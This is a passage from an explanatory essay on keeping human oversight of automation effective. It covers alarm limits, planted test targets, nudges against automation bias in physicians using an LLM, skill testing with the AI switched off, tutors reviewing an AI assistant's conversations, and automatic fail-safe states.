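The risk of reducing alarms too much is easier to see in hospitals. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates the effects of loosening three alarm limits slightly and making the monitor wait ten more seconds before sounding.

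| Alarm | Current limit | Looser limit | Largest possible cut, with the delay | Average limit anaesthesiologists thought reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | 90% | 88% | 55% | 88% |
| Low systolic blood pressure | 80 mmHg | 75 mmHg | 72% | 86 mmHg |
| Slow heart rate | 40 beats a minute | 35 beats a minute | 97% | 48 beats a minute |

The last column comes from a separate survey. The anaesthesiologists wanted blood pressure and heart rate alarms to sound sooner than the unit's current limits allow, so the changes that remove the most noise also conflict most with their judgement. A delay is safer for some alarms than others. Drew and colleagues calculated that limiting ventricular tachycardia alarms to episodes of at least ten seconds would have removed 85% of the true ones, and that the rest would all have been worth treating or recording.

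Results from hospitals that have tried to reduce alarms are mixed. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* reports a before-and-after study of anaesthesia staff in which adverse outcomes linked to how staff set the monitor's alarm limits fell from 25 in 30 cases to 14 in 30, and those linked to awareness of alarms fell from 23 to 11. The study had small samples and no comparison group. An American cardiac unit switched off alarms for several minor rhythm disturbances and delayed its oxygen alarm by ten seconds, but *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* concludes that these changes and ordinary staff training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

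Adjusting alarm limits for each patient seems better, provided the adjustment is large enough. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* found no significant change in heart-rate alarms after staff first adjusted a patient's limits. In one case someone lowered the limit from 50 beats a minute to 48, and the alarm sounded 41 more times in under three hours because the patient's heart rate stayed just below 48.

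*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of nine intensive-care studies, associates alarm management with fewer alarms and less fatigue. This is reasonable evidence that hospitals can make wards quieter. There is very little evidence that quieter wards are safer, because the studies rarely measured what happened to patients.

### Planting targets for people to find

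Baggage screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so many airports show them fake ones. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. The airport also gets a continuous measure of how many weapons each person finds. At many European airports, screeners who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they resume work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

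Planting targets makes targets less rare, which should also make people less likely to miss them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this on students who searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. In one experiment, they found 68.7% of the real targets in ordinary sessions and 74.4% in sessions with planted targets, without raising more false alarms. The benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common. It did not require immediate feedback, although people who received feedback did better overall.

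The experimenters added 50 pictures with planted targets to 150 ordinary ones, which doubled the share containing a target from 20% to 40%. Few workplaces could do anything similar. A breast-screening clinic that sees four cancers in every thousand women would have to plant about 16 more per thousand to raise the share to even 2%, and radiologists would have to read all the planted cases.

Planting only one kind of target, such as a T, did not make participants better at finding another, such as an O. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the targets planted most often. A screening service that planted only typical tumours might therefore not help its staff find unusual ones, and rehearsing one sensor fault at an industrial plant might not prepare operators for a different one.

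The fakes also need to look real, because a screener who learns to recognise them will score well without being any better at finding a weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

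Test alerts take up time that a control-room analyst could spend on real ones. If Norfolk Southern had added 15 test alerts to its analyst's 300, and each took two minutes, the average wait before the analyst could start on an alert would have risen from five minutes to seven. A control room with an overloaded analyst should reduce the number of alerts before adding tests. Someone also has to cancel each test alert before anyone acts on it. At Kenwood High School, where a false gun alert brought armed police, a test alert might have done the same.

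### Showing what the automation is doing

Planted targets give operators a reason to look, and a good display makes failures easier to see. A signaller using Automatic Route Setting sees what the software has selected only when the route appears. If the screen showed the next few selections and the predicted delays they were based on, the signaller could intervene in time. In the nuclear study that Vu and colleagues cite, operators supervised better with this kind of display. The display has to show the actual state of the equipment, unlike the lamp at Three Mile Island, which showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close.

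Explanations of a machine's conclusions have a weaker record. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when pictures explained the recommendations. It also cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that explanations do not guarantee that people will understand a system or intervene reliably.

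A diagram showing that pump three has stopped gives the operator a fact to compare with the flow reading, while an explanation of why an X-ray shows pneumonia is an argument for accepting the machine's answer, and it can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Staff may still want explanations. In *Alarm Management in Intensive Care*, nurses and physicians at a German hospital stressed that a smart alarm system's suggestions should be understandable and traceable for staff to trust it. Trust is useful only when the suggestion is right, so designers need to test whether people catch more errors with the explanation than without it.

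### Prompting people to reconsider

Designers can also try to direct operators' scrutiny to the cases where the automation is most likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 72 physicians trained to use AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

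Half the physicians in the trial received a "nudge", a change in presentation that leaves people free to choose. They first saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. Each recommendation then came with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green traffic light. The researchers derived these from the average judgement of three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

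Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored those with the nudge 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the difference on those cases would be about 15 points. This is one of the few randomised results showing that a change in presentation can reduce the harm from wrong AI advice. In the heart-sound trial, asking physicians to form their own view first did not help.

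It is less clear that the physicians became more careful. The traffic light showed them when other models had rated the answer as doubtful, and they could have scored higher just by following it. A third group, given a general reminder to check but no ratings, would have helped to show how much of the improvement came from greater care and how much from the ratings. The benefit also depends on the other models detecting the error. If they all made the same mistake about a rare disease, the light could be green when the physician most needed to think again. A hospital that adopts such a light should test it on errors the models are likely to share.

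### Why counting practice is not enough

US rules already require reactor operators and airline pilots to have recent practice, according to Gan and Gan. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job. An airline pilot needs at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

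Minimums like these are easy to check and stop people from returning to a demanding job after months away, but they don't test whether someone can do the difficult parts. The long-haul captains whom Haslbeck's team tested had, on average, landed more than three times as often as the US rule requires, yet a quarter of them flew a manual approach outside the limits of a licensing test. Landings also don't give pilots practice at navigating without the flight computer, and nearly all of Casner's pilots made a mistake at some point when they had to do this. Similarly, a reactor operator could complete seven shifts without handling a fault.

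Reactor operators take an operating test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. Aviation regulators have found it harder to track manual flying. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016, government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so.

A hospital that relies on physicians to catch an AI's errors could adapt the reactor rules. Gan and Gan propose measuring detection with the checker unavailable, and a scheduled test based on their proposal might run as follows:

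1. The hospital names the error that matters, such as a missed bleed on a brain scan, and decides what share physicians must find without the AI.
2. It assembles cases that nobody taking the test has seen, with answers that independent experts have settled. If real errors are too rare, it plants some.
3. Physicians judge some cases with the AI and others with it switched off, under normal time limits. The AI judges all the cases alone.
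4. Anyone who falls below the standard works under supervision until they pass. Everybody repeats the test with new cases after a fixed interval.

The score has to include false alarms, because a physician who flagged every scan would find every bleed. Sensitivity does this:

d′ = z(share of errors found) − z(share of sound cases wrongly flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve.

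| Physician, with the AI off | Errors found, of 100 | Sound cases wrongly flagged, of 100 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 1.64 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 1.68 |
| C | 80 | 5 | 2.49 |

Physician B finds many more errors than A but is barely better at telling errors from sound cases. B flags cases more readily, which A could learn to do in a day. Physician C is more skilled than both.

Testing the AI alone shows whether people are making good use of it. In the Gan and Gan model, squared d′ values add, so if a physician and an AI each have a d′ of 2 on independent evidence, the physician using the AI should reach about 2.8. A d′ of 2.2 would suggest that the two make the same mistakes or that the physician is deferring to the AI. Repeating the AI's test on current work would also reveal a decline like the one that most physicians in the heart-sound trial failed to report.

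Operators know when they are taking a test, so a test measures what they can do when they try. Errors planted during an ordinary shift come closer to measuring what they usually do. An employer needs both measures because more training will not help an operator who has the skill but has stopped checking.

Practice and testing take time. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) points out that full simulators are expensive and that tests on the job can disrupt the work. Practice on real work may also harm people. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy by 8 percentage points, switching it off for 100 examinations would leave about eight more patients with an undetected adenoma. The clinic could avoid much of this harm by hiding the AI's marks at first and showing them before the examination ends,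 so the endoscopist can go back and look. It could also use recorded examinations for practice, although these don't exercise camera steering.

In the Gan and Gan model, an organisation with a very good machine has little day-to-day reason to put resources into keeping staff competent. A fixed minimum is therefore more useful than a general instruction to do so, provided somebody tests whether the minimum works.

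### Giving a human sensor more to work with

Remote assistants and others who answer a machine's questions need a different remedy, because they may have plenty of skill but no way to use it. In Austin, a better prompt would have included separate questions about the vehicle and its signals, a "can't tell" option, and a notice that the car was set to drive on. A box for anything else the agent noticed would have let them mention the children.

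Some laboratory evidence suggests that the wording of a question affects how often people miss rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes an experiment in which people picked the object that looked most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. They no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. But the effect returned when other researchers added a second step asking whether the chosen object really was a target. An open question can improve what people look at, but the bias can still return when they have to decide whether to go or wait.

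Open questions and wider views take longer. If Waymo's agents answered one question per ride and a fuller prompt added ten seconds, 400,000 rides a week would require about 1,100 extra hours, or nearly a tenth of the agents' time. Waymo could limit the extra time by using the fuller prompt only where a wrong answer could injure someone, and keeping the short one for questions about whether a car is clean.

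Feedback on outcomes is easier to provide because the company already has the recording. It could show the agent what the car did next and whether the agent's answer was right. The feedback would need to include a sample of routine answers as well as the mistakes, or agents would misjudge how often they are wrong.

Agents also need the authority to keep a car stopped even when the software is ready to move it. A stopped car can block traffic or an ambulance, but an employer who disciplines agents for every unnecessary stop will soon discourage them from stopping cars at all. Employers who want agents to intervene have to accept some needless stops, just as the aircraft carrier that commended a sailor for reporting a lost tool accepted having to divert its planes.

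### Designing oversight as a job

All these remedies can fail if nobody has worked out who is supposed to do what. The framework by Gaube and colleagues gives organisations a way to check. To monitor a system, people need the relevant information, they have to notice it, and they have to interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be capable of acting, and an effective action must be available in the time left. Capability includes skill and authority, but also willingness and coordination with colleagues. Earlier accidents and experiments show what happens when one of these conditions is missing:

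| Condition | A case in which it was missing |
|---|---|
| Information is available | No message on Air France 447 clearly indicated that the speed readings disagreed |
| Somebody notices it | Norfolk Southern's analyst did not see the alert from Salem |
| They interpret it correctly | Operators at Three Mile Island took an unlit lamp to mean a closed valve |
| They are capable of acting | Casner's pilots made navigation errors without the flight computer |
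| They coordinate with others | The principal at Kenwood did not know that reviewers had cancelled the alert |
| An action is feasible in time | Uber's software alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before impact |

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template that a team fills in, and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. When they filled it in for the hiring case, they found that two people shared the oversight and each might leave it to the other. They tried the template on their own examples and did not test whether organisations that use it then catch more errors. Its main drawback is that it takes up the time of people who know the work, the technology and the rules, since no single person could fill it in well.

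*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of a real oversight job. Eight tutors on a German university's statistics course oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and mentioned it less and less at their weekly meetings.

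In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, send messages to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions once to reflect what the tutors had been asking for.

Tutors particularly liked the filter, which let them choose conversations worth reading, and the sharing page, which one said created "a sense of community". Ratings of their mastery of the task rose for seven of the eight. However, all but one rated the work as only as sociable as before or less so. They also still doubted that their comments made any difference, with good reason, because the course used them to change the assistant only once.

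The tutors also gave contradictory advice. One tutor noticed a problem in one conversation and the opposite problem in another, and several asked for a shared standard. A better screen could show tutors where they disagree, but the teaching staff would still have to decide how the assistant should behave. Similarly, a hospital that asks nurses to report "inappropriate" AI advice would have to define what counts as inappropriate.

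The study was small, the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and nobody counted how many of the assistant's errors they caught before and after. The stakes were far lower than in a control room, but the study is still useful evidence about motivation, which most experiments are too short to examine. People who review a machine's work for months without seeing any result are likely to put less effort into it, and the remedy is to act on their reports and tell them what changed. That takes engineers' time, which an employer may not have allowed for when it assigned the reviewing to somebody else.

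### Removing the operator from the emergency

Some of these jobs may not be worth redesigning. If an operator can't act in time or is sure to be out of practice, an engineer can design the system to reach a safe state by itself. One item on the Energy Institute's checklist is whether some alarms prompt an operator to do something that the plant should do automatically. Gan and Gan note that an organisation may need little reserve of human skill where a service can safely pause.

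Whether an operator can intervene often depends on how much time a warning leaves. Uber's warning came so late that only a machine could have acted on it. A ship's master with twenty minutes to avoid another vessel has time to check the radar, call the other ship and think.

The harm done by needless stops also matters, because an automatic stop reacts to false alarms as well as true ones. With a detector whose positive predictive value is 1.9%, only about one stop in 53 would be needed. That might be acceptable for a machine tool that restarts in a minute but intolerable for a refinery, where stopping and restarting are themselves hazardous. In such a plant, it is worth keeping a person who can easily cancel false alarms, if the process allows enough time.

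The machine can also make itself safe before a person decides anything, as Aurora's trucks are meant to do if nobody answers a request for help. A human assistant can then interpret an odd scene and decide when the truck may continue, without having to react quickly. This works only if the truck detects that it needs help. A truck that misjudges a scene with high confidence will neither stop nor request help, so the fallback needs a separate way of detecting danger, such as an independent sensor that can apply the brakes.

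Like operators' skills, automatic fallbacks need upkeep and realistic tests, because a valve that hasn't moved for five years may stick when it is needed. Engineers must also keep the skills to repair and restart the system. Some systems can't quickly reach a safe state. An airliner at 35,000 feet can't simply stop, so until its automation can handle every failure that leads to a landing, its pilots will have to practise for the remaining failures.
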